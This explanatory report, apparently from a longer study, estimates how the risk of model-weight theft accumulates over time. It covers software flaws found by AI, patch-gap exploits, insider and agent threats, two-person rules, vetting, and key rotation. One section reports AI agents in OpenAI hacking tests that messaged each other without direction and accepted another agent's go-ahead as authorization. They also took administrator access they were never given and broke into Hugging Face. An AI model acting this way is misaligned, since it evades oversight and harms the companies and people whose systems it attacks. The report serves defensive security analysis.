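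The Cambridge group was trying to explain a measurement by Adams, who had reviewed the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems and found that the failure rate fell as k/t instead of exponentially. Adams's figures for a large number of commercial products also show roughly the same number of flaws in each tenfold range of rarity, as in the table, with fewer among the most common ones. Bishop and Bloomfield published a similar result in December 1996, seven months after the Cambridge group first presented theirs. Their proof needs more restrictive assumptions. Engineers already had a similar rule of thumb that software meant to run for 10,000 hours between failures needs at least 10,000 hours of testing.

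The law applies to any type of flaw that the program has many of, including flaws that leak secrets. But t counts only the kind of tests that the defenders ran. Brady and colleagues observe that when a debugging team passes its finished program to another tester, the new tester often finds important flaws quickly, because each team concentrates on what it knows. An attacker is also a new tester, and has good reason to try tests that the defenders did not run.

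Defenders gain if the attacker needs two flaws. When the yearly chance of getting through each of two independent layers falls as 1/t, the chance of getting through both in the same year falls as 1/t². Those yearly chances add up to a finite total, so the attacker may never succeed. The gain shrinks if the attacker can keep one flaw secret while searching for the other. A flaw that has survived long testing is hard to find, so defenders will probably need a long time to find it too. The decline then moves back toward 1/t, which makes compromise certain eventually, though perhaps not for thousands of years.

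### Four and a half years of OpenBSD

Ozment (2005), in *Software Security Growth Modeling*, looked for a decline of this kind in the security flaws of OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers audit their code and publish every change. Ozment used the record of changes to find when each flaw was introduced and when it was fixed. The study counted only flaws already present when version 2.2 came out, so that flaws added later could not obscure a decline.

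Between December 1997 and May 2002, people found 68 independent flaws, or 79 if related flaws found together are counted separately. They found 19 in 1998, 17 each in 1999 and 2000, 13 in 2001, and 2 in the first five months of 2002. Ozment tried seven standard models of software reliability on these dates, and three fitted acceptably. In the most accurate one, the discovery rate falls from about one flaw every 17 days to one every 32. That model implies that people had found 58 percent of the flaws by May 2002, and another of the three implies about half.

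A fall from 0.059 to 0.031 in four and a half years is about 13 percent a year. Finding a flaw is not the same as stealing weights, but if a yearly risk of 2 percent fell at that pace forever, the cumulative risk would level off at about 14 percent. The pace probably wouldn't last, because in the best-fitting model the rate eventually falls only as 1/t.

The discovery rate may also not have fallen at all. Ozment ran a standard test for whether events are becoming rarer, and could not rule out a constant rate at the 95 percent level. Rescorla had earlier found no clear trend in a different database. Ozment's explanation is that interest in computer security grew rapidly during those years, so more people were probably searching OpenBSD for flaws in 2002 than in 1997. The extra searching would turn up more flaws and hide a real improvement in the code. Ozment could not correct for this because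 nobody had recorded how many people were searching or how skilled they were.

### Firefox under AI search

AI has since increased the amount of searching far more. In February 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, began using frontier models to look for flaws in it. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports the first results. Firefox 148 included fixes for 22 security bugs found with Claude Opus 4.6, and Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 found with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

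Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, which means that normal use of the browser, such as opening a web page, could trigger them. Its engineers generally don't check whether a bug would make a working exploit, so the number that attackers could actually use is smaller. Some of the bugs that the models found had been in the code for 15 or 20 years. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that Gemini helped Chrome's security team in a similar way, by finding a way out of the browser's sandbox that had lasted more than 13 years. Such old flaws fit the k/t law well, because years of competent testing had removed the common flaws and left the rare ones.

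Mozilla nevertheless argues in its post that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all. In the past, an attacker could spend months of expert labor on one flaw that automated tools would miss. Mozilla has found no category of flaw that human experts can discover and Mythos can't, so defenders can now do the same work cheaply across the whole program. The models also haven't found anything that an elite human researcher could not have found. Mozilla takes this as a sign that better models will not uncover entirely new kinds of flaws, since Firefox has a modular design that people can understand.

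This is compatible with the k/t law, which holds only while rarer flaws remain to be found. Ten million tests would almost certainly remove all six flaws in the table above, and the failure rate would begin to fall exponentially as testing approached that number. Mozilla is in effect betting that AI can find all the flaws in a program as large as Firefox.

### Whether discovery was slowing by late 2026

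Software flaws showed little sign of running out. Mozilla's engineers wrote in May that they had not yet found all of Firefox's latent bugs. From February to October they released more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025, according to Antipov's *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found another 81 unknown flaws in the browser after Mythos had already searched it, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Brady and colleagues would expect a new tester to find flaws that an earlier one had missed.

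The number of flaws fixed in each Firefox release isn't falling either. A release in late September fixed 76 (Antipov, *Мozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими*, 2026). Firefox 158 fixed 77 in mid-October (eSecurity Planet, *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes*, 2026). Firefox 159 fixed 167 on October 27, 108 of them high severity (Security NEXT, *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開*, 2026).

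These numbers are not good evidence of a trend. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla used to group the memory flaws its own staff found under one public entry, and now publishes an entry for each. They warn that such counts are not a reliable measure of security, because companies need not list flaws they find themselves. Chrome's figures are no easier to compare. Google fixed a record 429 flaws in the whole of June, while the 52 that Arghire (2026) counts in *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* were fixed in a single October update.

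Mozilla is also putting more work into security fixes, which took up 27 percent of the Firefox team's engineering effort in November, up from about 10 percent a year earlier, 何 (2026) reports in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*. Mozilla could test whether flaws are running out by repeatedly running the same model, with the same amount of computing, on the code that already existed in February and checking whether it finds fewer flaws each time. Without a measure like that, the Firefox counts have the same weakness as the OpenBSD ones.

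### New code, equal tools and late patches

Both the k/t law and Mozilla's argument assume that programmers stop adding flaws. Brady and colleagues point out that most failures in a program built largely from well-tested parts will come from the new code. Suppose a company adds the same amount of code every year, deletes none, and tests all of it equally. In the tenth year, the code from the first year fails a tenth as often as it did when it was new, but the company has added nine more batches since then. The program as a whole therefore fails 2.9 times as often as in its first year.

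AI could make this worse by writing code faster than anyone can check it. *AI Security Priorities* warns that AI-generated code can speed up the spread of vulnerable software, and its experts ranked research on generating secure code fifth in importance among the field's tasks. In a footnote to its optimistic post, Mozilla says that if AI-written programs become too complex for people to understand, their flaws may multiply at least as fast as the ability to find them. The Firefox team now scans code changes as well as existing code, which should catch some new mistakes before they reach users.

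If attackers and defenders each run a fixed number of tests a year, the attackers' yearly chance of finding a flaw falls as 1/t, because the defenders' tests accumulate. But if AI lets both sides double their testing every year, the yearly chance stops falling, because the attackers run about as many tests in the latest year as the defenders ran in all earlier years combined. Under these conditions, the chance keeps falling only if defenders increase their testing faster than attackers do.

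For now, defenders have the advantage of early access to the strongest models. Mozilla believes this let it find many deep flaws before attackers had comparable tools. Defenders would lose this advantage if attackers obtained the strongest weights, so one theft of weights would make the next easier. The tools are strong enough for this to matter. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber built 948 working exploits for the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers run. Each exploit gives someone with limited access to a machine more control over it.

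Finding a flaw first doesn't help if the fix arrives late. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) agrees with Mozilla that AI favors the defenders, but only if they can write patches and get them to users quickly. Mozilla publishes fixes in Firefox's source code before it ships them, and during this delay, known as the patch gap, an attacker can study a fix to work out the flaw behind it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested how well GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August, could exploit the patch gap.

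The researchers gave GLM 5.3 a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and everything that was public by that version's release date. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, and it did the rest on its own. The task was to build a web page that would read a file from the visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. The model succeeded against all six versions the researchers tried, which were all the versions current between September 17 and October 26, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). The computing cost about $1,000 per version, which is within a lone amateur's budget on RAND's scale of attackers.

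Mozilla has halved its release cycle and moved to weekly updates. It also plans to release fixes for different layers of the browser at different times, Antipov writes, so that the published fixes never reveal a complete chain of flaws at once. An AI company has one advantage over a browser maker, which is that it controls its own servers and can install an update within hours. But it often has to wait for a supplier to release the fix, and its employees use the same browsers as everyone else. Hasty updates are also risky. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned in November that the many flaws AI is finding could lead to more outages if companies handle them badly.

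### Small programs that stop changing

A commenter on Schneier's post objects to writing incorrect software and then hunting for the mistakes. People find more bugs every time they look harder, the commenter argues, so they should design a program to be correct, prove that it is, and check the proof. Computer scientists call this formal verification. Programmers write an exact statement of what the program must and must not do, and then a mathematical proof that the code satisfies it for every possible input. Another program checks each step of the proof. Testing covers only a sample of inputs, so it can miss a rare one that an attacker might find.

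Formally verifying software takes a lot of labor. In the best-known example, researchers completed a proof in 2009 for seL4, the core of an operating system. They spent about 20 person-years verifying roughly 8,700 lines of code. At that rate, a million lines would take more than 2,000 person-years, and the proof would need more work after every change. AI could greatly reduce the human labor by writing proofs, because a proof checker can reject a bad proof no matter who wrote it. People would still have to decide what the program should do.

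A company could keep its weights in a weight enclave, an isolated part of a data center from which little data can leave, and verify only the small program that controls what goes out, rather than everything it runs. If that program really is the only way out, a flaw in the much larger software inside the enclave wouldn't let an attacker remove the weights, though the attacker might still be able to use the model where it is. *AI Security Priorities* ranks formal verification ninth in importance and gives preventing unauthorized copying as an example of its use.

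Design changes that take less work than a full proof can remove whole classes of attack. Security researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by altering the templates from which the browser's privileged code builds objects. Mozilla locked the templates instead of fixing each case, and its engineers later saw the AI models try this kind of escape many times and fail. Mozilla also writes new code in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors, but says it cannot stop everything to rewrite decades of older code.

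Keeping the program small and unchanged would help even without a proof. The k/t law describes large programs with flaws of every degree of rarity. A small program may have only a handful, and if nobody adds to it, testing can run longer than the rarest flaw typically takes to appear, after which the risk falls exponentially. But the program's surroundings can still change. Brady and colleagues warn that a change in how people use a system can trigger flaws that had been harmless for years, and a company that replaces its chips or network every few years will keep making such changes.

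A proof is also only as good as its assumptions. The statement of what the program must do may leave something out, the chip may not behave as its maker describes, and an attacker with an administrator's password may not need a flaw at all. Mistakes in the statement or the proof add to the risk differently from ordinary flaws. If there is a 0.1 percent chance that the verified program has such a mistake, the mistake can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the cumulative risk, however many years pass, as long as nobody changes the program. But every revision brings another chance of a mistake. At 0.1 percent per revision, a company that revises the program every month adds about 1.2 percent of risk a year, with no decline, while one that revises it once a decade adds 0.01 percent a year.

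## People and AI agents with access

Perfect software would still obey an administrator with the right password. The people who can reach a model's weights include the engineers who run the servers, the technicians who replace chips, and contractors, one of whom figures in the Claude Mythos case. Suppose n people have enough access to take the weights, and each has the same chance p of betraying the company in a given year, either by stealing the weights or by helping someone else steal them. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

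1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 in 10,000, the yearly risk is about 1 percent for 100 people and 9.5 percent for 1,000.

Fixing a software flaw removes it for good, but catching one thief does not stop a colleague from stealing the weights the next year. The yearly insider risk therefore stays constant unless p, each person's yearly chance of stealing the weights, or n, the number of people with access, falls. If p is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one theft over thirty years is 26 percent with 100 people and 95 percent with 1,000. For a given p, the total risk depends only on the person-years of access, so ten people with access for a century create the same 9.5 percent risk as 1,000 people with access for one year.

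A company can lower n only so far, because some people need access to run the machines. If n can't go below ten, lowering it can't bring the yearly risk below 0.1 percent, and only a lower p would reduce the risk further. If n grows by 10 percent a year, p has to fall by about 9 percent a year to keep the risk constant.

Real employees do not all have the same p. Suppose ten of 1,000 employees each have a yearly chance of 1 percent, and the other 990 would never betray the company. The average is still 1 in 10,000, and the yearly risk is still about 9.6 percent. But finding and removing eight of the ten would cut the risk to about 2 percent, whereas removing eight people from a staff who all had the same p would make almost no difference. So the value of vetting depends on how unevenly the risk is spread. If the risk were uneven and the staff fixed, the company would also become safer with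 time as untrustworthy employees left or were discovered, much as testing removes flaws from a program. But new hires can add risk, as new code can add flaws, and people who were trustworthy when they joined can change.

### Estimates of p from spies and leaks

The best public evidence on betrayal comes from governments. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the US Defense Department, examined 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offenses. Sixty-seven of them began in 1990 or later, or about 2.6 a year. If four million Americans held security clearances at any one time, which is roughly right, then p, the chance that one of them begins such an offense in a given year, is about 1 in 1.6 million. Some of the 67 had no clearance, which inflates this estimate, but it also omits spies who were never caught, which lowers it, perhaps by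 a lot.

The Cato Institute (2021) calculated a similar rate for foreign-born residents of the United States, of whom about 1 in 2.2 million are caught spying each year. Most of those residents have no secrets to pass on, so this rate is a poor guide to how often insiders spy.

In 2016, the physicist David Grimes published a model of how long a conspiracy can stay secret. It gives each member a small yearly chance, p, of exposing the secret, so the group's yearly chance of exposure follows the same formula as insider risk. He estimated p from secrets that did come out, such as the surveillance program that Edward Snowden revealed. The original equation held only for a constant yearly risk, but Grimes had also applied it to groups whose members die off. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaces it with an equation that uses the area under the hazard curve. The results for groups of constant size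 still stand. In one example, 5,000 people each have a yearly chance of 1 in 200,000, which gives the group a 2.5 percent chance of exposure each year and even odds of exposure after 28 years.

*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail*, a philosophical critique, argues that Grimes's study has serious flaws and that it is hard to know how many conspiracies succeed. A sample of exposed secrets makes exposure look more likely than it is. The estimate also describes leakers, who want the public to know and need only talk to a reporter, whereas someone stealing weights has to move a very large file in secret. Grimes's p is probably more relevant to the loss of research ideas.

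The espionage record is a closer comparison, but foreign intelligence services can choose among millions of people with clearances, while perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand people can reach a frontier model's weights. Each person with access to the weights is therefore likely to get far more attention. RAND's experts gave the most capable state operations a better than 80 percent chance of bribing someone inside an average technology company. If they are roughly right, p depends heavily on who makes the offer, and it will rise as the weights become more valuable.

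The AI companies' own record cannot narrow the range much. If five companies each gave 1,000 people access for four years, that would make 20,000 person-years. By the rule of three, a clean record of that length excludes only values of p above about 1 in 6,700, and only if someone would have noticed a theft. The plausible values therefore lead to very different totals:

| Yearly chance per person | Where it comes from | 100 people, one year | 1,000 people, one year | 1,000 people, thirty years |
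|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1.6 million | Known spies, per person with a clearance | 0.006% | 0.06% | 2% |
| 1 in 200,000 | Example from the model of leaks | 0.05% | 0.5% | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Illustration | 1% | 9.5% | 95% |

Herbig's study is more useful on how betrayal happens. Of the 67 recent offenders, 60 percent volunteered, usually by contacting a foreign embassy. Foreign intelligence services recruited about a quarter, and family or friends recruited most of the other recruits. Money was a motive for 28 percent, down from 45 percent in the 1980s, and 68 percent received no payment. Paying high salaries and watching for foreign recruiters would therefore address only part of the problem. Three-quarters of the offenders passed on information before anyone stopped them.

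### The Ding and OpenAI cases

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. According to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China that planned to train large AI models. In December 2023, shortly before he left Google, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

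A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On August 20 the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stand, and each carries a maximum of ten years. On September 1 the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

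Ding did not take weights, but his case is relevant to protecting them. His thefts began three years after he joined, while a Chinese start-up was trying to recruit him, so a background check at hiring might well have found nothing. His short sentence also suggests that fear of prison may do little to lower p for an employee who expects to make a fortune.

The other case has not reached trial. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged in behind a television in an executive conference room, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. On October 9, the FBI arrested an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, and prosecutors charged him with secretly recording conversations. He had no authority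 to attend meetings in that room.

*Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the engineer has pleaded not guilty and that his trial begins on January 20, 2027. He faces up to five years in prison, and prosecutors have not charged him with espionage. OpenAI has said it found no proof that he took source code or customer data, and the company statement that Tucker quotes also covers weights. If the charge is true, OpenAI found the device quickly, but the engineer had tried to get information well beyond what his job allowed. A count of the people with authorized access to the weights would leave out such an employee.

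### AI agents as insiders

An insider can now be an AI model. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), one of the leaders of the SL5 Task Force, urged companies to treat their own AI models as a new type of insider threat. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed how such insiders can behave.

OpenAI had intended most of the agents in its hacking tests to work separately. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the agents, without any human directing them to, found ways to exchange messages, divided up the work of breaking in, and gained full administrator access to a group of OpenAI's own research servers.

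One agent reasoned that it should not attack a real company and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization and carried on. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the others from transferring private data.

One OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this activity was. The alert that exposed the whole operation came on July 19. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs.

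The insider formula needs changes before it fits agents. For people, n is the number with access. For agents, n also has to include any that could give themselves access, because the July agents had no permission to administer the research servers and used their own skill to get in. As models improve, n could include most of the agents a company runs.

The amount of work matters more than the number of agents, because one agent can do in a day what takes a person months. If a company's agents completed a million tasks a day, and one in 100 million led to an attempt to take the weights, there would be between three and four attempts a year. After the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in the same test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. A hundredfold cut would reduce the attempts to about one every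 27 years, a far larger improvement than could be expected from vetting people. But if the amount of work grew tenfold each year, attempts would return to the old rate in two years.

Copies of a model also do not act independently. If 10,000 agents each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of betraying the company in a year, the chance of at least one betrayal would be 63 percent. But copies share the same weights, so a harmful tendency in one is probably in all of them. The risk therefore comes mostly with each new model, an example of what Gan calls step hazard. If every new model had a 1 percent chance of bringing in such a tendency unnoticed, a company that introduced four models a year would face a yearly risk of about 4 percent, however many copies it ran. But if this happened, thousands of copies would betray the company at once, and they might help each other.

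Monitoring can reduce the risk if it covers everything the agents do. Before the incident, OpenAI had an automated system that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it did not run the system on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or tested with access to tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

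Companies can also limit what each agent may do. *AI Security Priorities* ranks detailed permission rules for agents third in importance among all the field's tasks, ahead of confidential computing. An agent that writes research code doesn't need to read the weights file or change its own permissions. Such rules work only if the agent can't find a flaw in the software that enforces them, and the July agents found several previously unknown flaws.

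### Fewer people and closer vetting

The simplest way to reduce the risk from human insiders is to give fewer people access. If each person with access poses a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, cutting their number from 1,000 to 50 lowers the total yearly risk from 9.5 to 0.5 percent. In May 2025, Thiergart said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard written for the SL5 Task Force, sets out a stricter arrangement. The weights stay in enclaves, and researchers write and try out code elsewhere. Code enters an enclave only after it has been tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may program interactively inside. Most researchers can then work on a model without being able to copy it.

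The standard assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, according to how close it brings a person to the weights and the systems that protect them. The checks and duties increase with the level:

| Level | Checks and monitoring | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Detailed background form, periodic criminal checks, account audits | Confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring |
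| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Verified interviews with the employee and references | Giving notice of travel, following two-person rules |
| SenL-5 | The same interviews, with intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems | Special rules for custodians of the weights, limits on later jobs |

The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. It also rescreens anyone who moves to a more sensitive job or whose behavior raises concern. If an employee becomes a threat at a random moment, the next scheduled check at the highest level is six and a half months away on average. Ding copied files for a year, so such a check might have caught him while he was still copying them, but a thief with direct access to the weights might need only days.

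Continuous monitoring is meant to cover the gap. The standard draws on guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which cites compelling evidence that conflicts with colleagues and disgruntled behavior often precede some kinds of insider crime. NIST also warns that using personnel records to look for these signs raises serious privacy concerns. Resentment is a common motive in Herbig's cases, so a company that monitors its staff too heavily could raise p.

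Better vetting and fewer insiders can each lower insider risk, but neither makes it keep falling. If better vetting halves p, the yearly risk halves once and then stays flat. For the risk to fall steadily, the company would have to keep finding improvements of the same size while foreign intelligence services kept raising their offers.

### When the second person does not help

A two-person rule requires two authorized people to approve a dangerous action, such as copying the weights or changing who can read them. In the draft SL5 standard, at least one of them has to be a SenL-5 custodian. The company enforces the rule with software that blocks the action until both people approve, or by splitting a key among its holders. The rule also applies to the shielded rooms that house the hardware, where two authorized people have to be present at all times and only SenL-5 staff may enter without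 an escort.

In theory the gain is large. If each of 100 people has a 1 in 10,000 chance (p) of turning in a given year, the chance that two of them turn independently in the same year is about 0.005 percent, some 200 times lower than the chance that one does. The two would also have to find each other, so the chance that they act together is lower still.

But a thief who needs a partner will look for one. If q is the chance that the second person either joins the thief or approves the request without checking it, the yearly risk is roughly n × p × q. If one approach in ten succeeds, the risk for 100 people is 0.1 percent a year, twenty times the figure for independent betrayals. One in ten may not be too pessimistic, given how often family and friends recruited the spies in Herbig's study. John Walker, a Navy radioman who spied for 20 years, built a ring of helpers. An intelligence service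 could also try to bribe two custodians itself.

Rubber-stamping can do more damage than collusion because it requires only one malicious insider. A custodian who has approved hundreds of legitimate requests may stop reading new ones. If custodians approve half of all requests without reading them, the rule only halves the risk, from 1 to 0.5 percent a year.

NIST advises organizations to make collusion harder by rotating who approves requests. Suppose the company picks the second person at random from the other 99 for each weekly operation. A thief with one accomplice would wait about two years on average to be paired with them, which gives the company more time to notice something wrong. A thief with several accomplices would wait less. Rotation doesn't stop people from approving requests without checking them, but a company could measure how often this happens by inserting harmless requests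 that a careful person would refuse and counting how many are approved.

An AI agent could act as the second approver and would never get bored. But it would add little protection if the first party were a copy of the same model, since both would probably have the same weakness. Approvals can also fail as one did in July, when an agent accepted another agent's go-ahead. The SL5 draft also warns that attackers may write code to fool an AI reviewer.

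Together, the remedies can still reduce the yearly risk a lot. Suppose a company cuts the number of people with access from 1,000 to 50, halves p through vetting, and has a second person who stops nine out of ten thefts. At the illustrative p, the yearly risk falls from 9.5 percent to 0.025 percent. If the company never relaxes these rules, the cumulative risk is 0.75 percent over thirty years and 2.5 percent over a century. That may be low enough for a model that needs guarding for a few decades, although the yearly risk is no longer falling.

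### Recruitment, speed and private vetting

Strict vetting could drive away the people who build the models. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a license to give any foreign person access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, including its own foreign employees, until the department lifted the order on June 30.

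Just Security proposes vetting people by what they can access and whom they deal with, instead of by nationality. Defense contractors have long screened staff for regular travel to certain countries, business ties there and continuing contact with agents of those governments. Most employees at an AI company would need only a light check, and only the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would need the strictest check. The Cato figure gives this approach some support, because a rule excluding all foreign-born researchers would turn away a very large number of honest people for every spy.

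In 2025, Thiergart objected that US security clearances take too long for the AI industry and that dividing information as strictly as government programs do would make research prohibitively slow. Weight enclaves avoid some of this delay, since researchers outside them can keep sharing ideas and running experiments. Work inside the enclaves slows more, because every code change has to wait for testing and a signature. Even a modest delay would matter to a company in a close race, and the draft standard includes no estimate of how long the delays would be.

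Private companies also cannot investigate people as thoroughly as a government can. According to RAND's work on government vetting, an employee can get a security clearance only if a federal agency sponsors the application and the job requires access to classified information. In California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, an employer that hires an outside investigator to check a job candidate must disclose the investigation's scope, get written consent and let the candidate request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because companies should not show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject.

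A presidential memorandum of June 2026 offers a partial solution: it lists vetting among the tasks that security agencies may help AI companies with. The government could keep the sensitive information and tell the company only whether it recommends giving someone access. Congress could also exempt a small set of sensitive jobs from the state rules. Thiergart and colleagues accept that private vetting has inherent limits and leave open whether it can ever be enough for SL5. Government help would improve the checks, but it would also give officials influence over who controls the weights, which is a danger if the government might one day try to seize them.

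## Keys, credentials and old copies

An insider who copies an encrypted weights file can't use it without the key, a secret number that unscrambles the data. AES-256, a standard encryption method for large files, uses a key of 256 bits, or 32 bytes, and no computer that anyone knows how to build could try all the possible keys. A company that encrypts its stored weights can concentrate on guarding 32 bytes instead of several terabytes.

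A key's small size also makes it easier to steal. A network monitor has a fair chance of detecting terabytes of weights leaving the network, but a key fits in a text message or on a slip of paper. Encryption mainly protects weights in storage, because servers have to decrypt them to run the model. Those servers therefore need the key too, although some chips can hold keys where ordinary software can't read them.

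### Why a new key does not protect a stolen file

Companies can replace most keys. *Pushed by Accident* (2022), a study of how developers handle secrets, mentions that the code-sharing site GitHub once accidentally published a private key that its servers used to prove their identity. GitHub replaced it. A key used for signing or logging in works only while other machines accept it, so its owner can make it useless by telling those machines to reject it.

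A decryption key works without anyone having to accept it. A company can re-encrypt its own copies of the weights under a new key, but an encrypted copy stolen earlier still opens with the old key. The thief can keep the file for years and wait for that key to leak.

Suppose that each year there is a 1 percent chance that someone copies the encrypted file and an independent 1 percent chance that someone steals the key, and that the two thieves would combine what they stole. If the key never changes, the thefts can happen decades apart and still produce usable weights. The chance that both have happened is 0.01 percent after one year and 6.8 percent after thirty. The yearly risk rises from 0.01 to about 0.4 percent over that time, because one of the two thefts is increasingly likely to have already happened. If the company instead changes the key every year, re-encrypts its copies and destroys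 the old key, both thefts have to happen in the same year, and the total risk over thirty years is 0.3 percent.

Old backups can undo this gain. A backup from 2024 opens only with the 2024 key, so a company that keeps the backup unchanged must also keep the key. Before destroying the key, the company has to find every copy that depends on it and re-encrypt or delete each one.

Changing keys also doesn't help if the cipher itself weakens. In the example, there is a 26 percent chance that someone copies an encrypted file within thirty years, and a mathematical break in the cipher would open every such copy, whichever key was used. Known quantum attacks would weaken AES-256 much less than the older public-key methods that many computers use to send each other keys. But a thief who copied the file and also recorded its key in transit could break the public-key method, recover the key and open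 the file. Newer methods designed to resist quantum computers protect only the keys that a company sends after adopting them.

### Microsoft's seven-year-old key

In 2023 hackers used a stolen signing key to read the email of senior American officials. According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), Microsoft created the key in 2016 to sign tokens, which show an email server that a user has logged in. Microsoft planned to retire the key in March 2021.

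Microsoft changed the keys in this system infrequently and by hand. In 2021 it stopped altogether because of a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. It had planned to automate the changes, as it had in its system for business customers, but had not done so. It also had no automatic alert to tell the responsible teams how old the active keys were. In May 2023 the key was seven years old and still valid, two years after it should have been retired.

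That month a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which the Board describes as affiliated with China, used the key to sign its own tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft's email service checked tokens let it open business and government accounts too. The group got into mailboxes at 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

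The State Department noticed the intrusion first, through an alert it had built on a log that Microsoft included only in a more expensive license. Microsoft cancelled the key in late June. The group almost immediately began sending phishing emails to get back into the same mailboxes, which Microsoft took as a sign that the cancellation had worked. But the group kept the emails it had already downloaded. Similarly, a thief who had already decrypted a company's model weights would still have them after the company cancelled the stolen key.

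Nobody has established how or when the group got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including an insider who stole the key as it was created and an adversary with a quantum computer. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a file of a computer's memory saved after a failure. It soon realized that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key, but did not correct the announcement until March 2024. It also had no logs that could show the theft, and the Board could not rule out that the group had taken other keys. Without knowing how the group got the key, Microsoft could not be sure that it had fixed the weakness, so the risk of another theft may have been as high as before.

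The Board found that Microsoft lacked controls that other large cloud providers had, so the case doesn't show how well the best-run companies guard their keys. But Microsoft did have warnings. Researchers link the same group to the 2011 theft of secret keys from the security company RSA. Those keys generated the login codes on SecurID tokens, small devices that tens of millions of people used at the time. Each device had its key built in, so replacing a key meant replacing the device.

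### Leaked keys that still work years later

The best-known figures on leaked keys come from GitGuardian, which sells software for finding them. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets, such as passwords and keys, added to public code on GitHub in 2025, 34 percent more than in 2024. The number of public code changes grew by 43 percent, though, so secrets per change fell by about 6 percent. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), a paper on how AI agents handle credentials, warns that such vendor counts depend on which secrets the detector recognizes and how it treats duplicates, and that finding a secret doesn't show that it works.

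How long a leaked secret keeps working matters more for the yearly risk. GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022. Nearly 70 percent still worked in January 2025, and over 64 percent in January 2026. This means about 8 or 9 percent of the secrets that still worked in January 2025 stopped working over the next year. At that rate, it would take more than seven years for half of the rest to stop working. Replacing a secret is rarely simple, because people have copied it into several programs and shared it between teams. Many teams do nothing for fear of breaking something, much as Microsoft stopped changing its keys after the outage.

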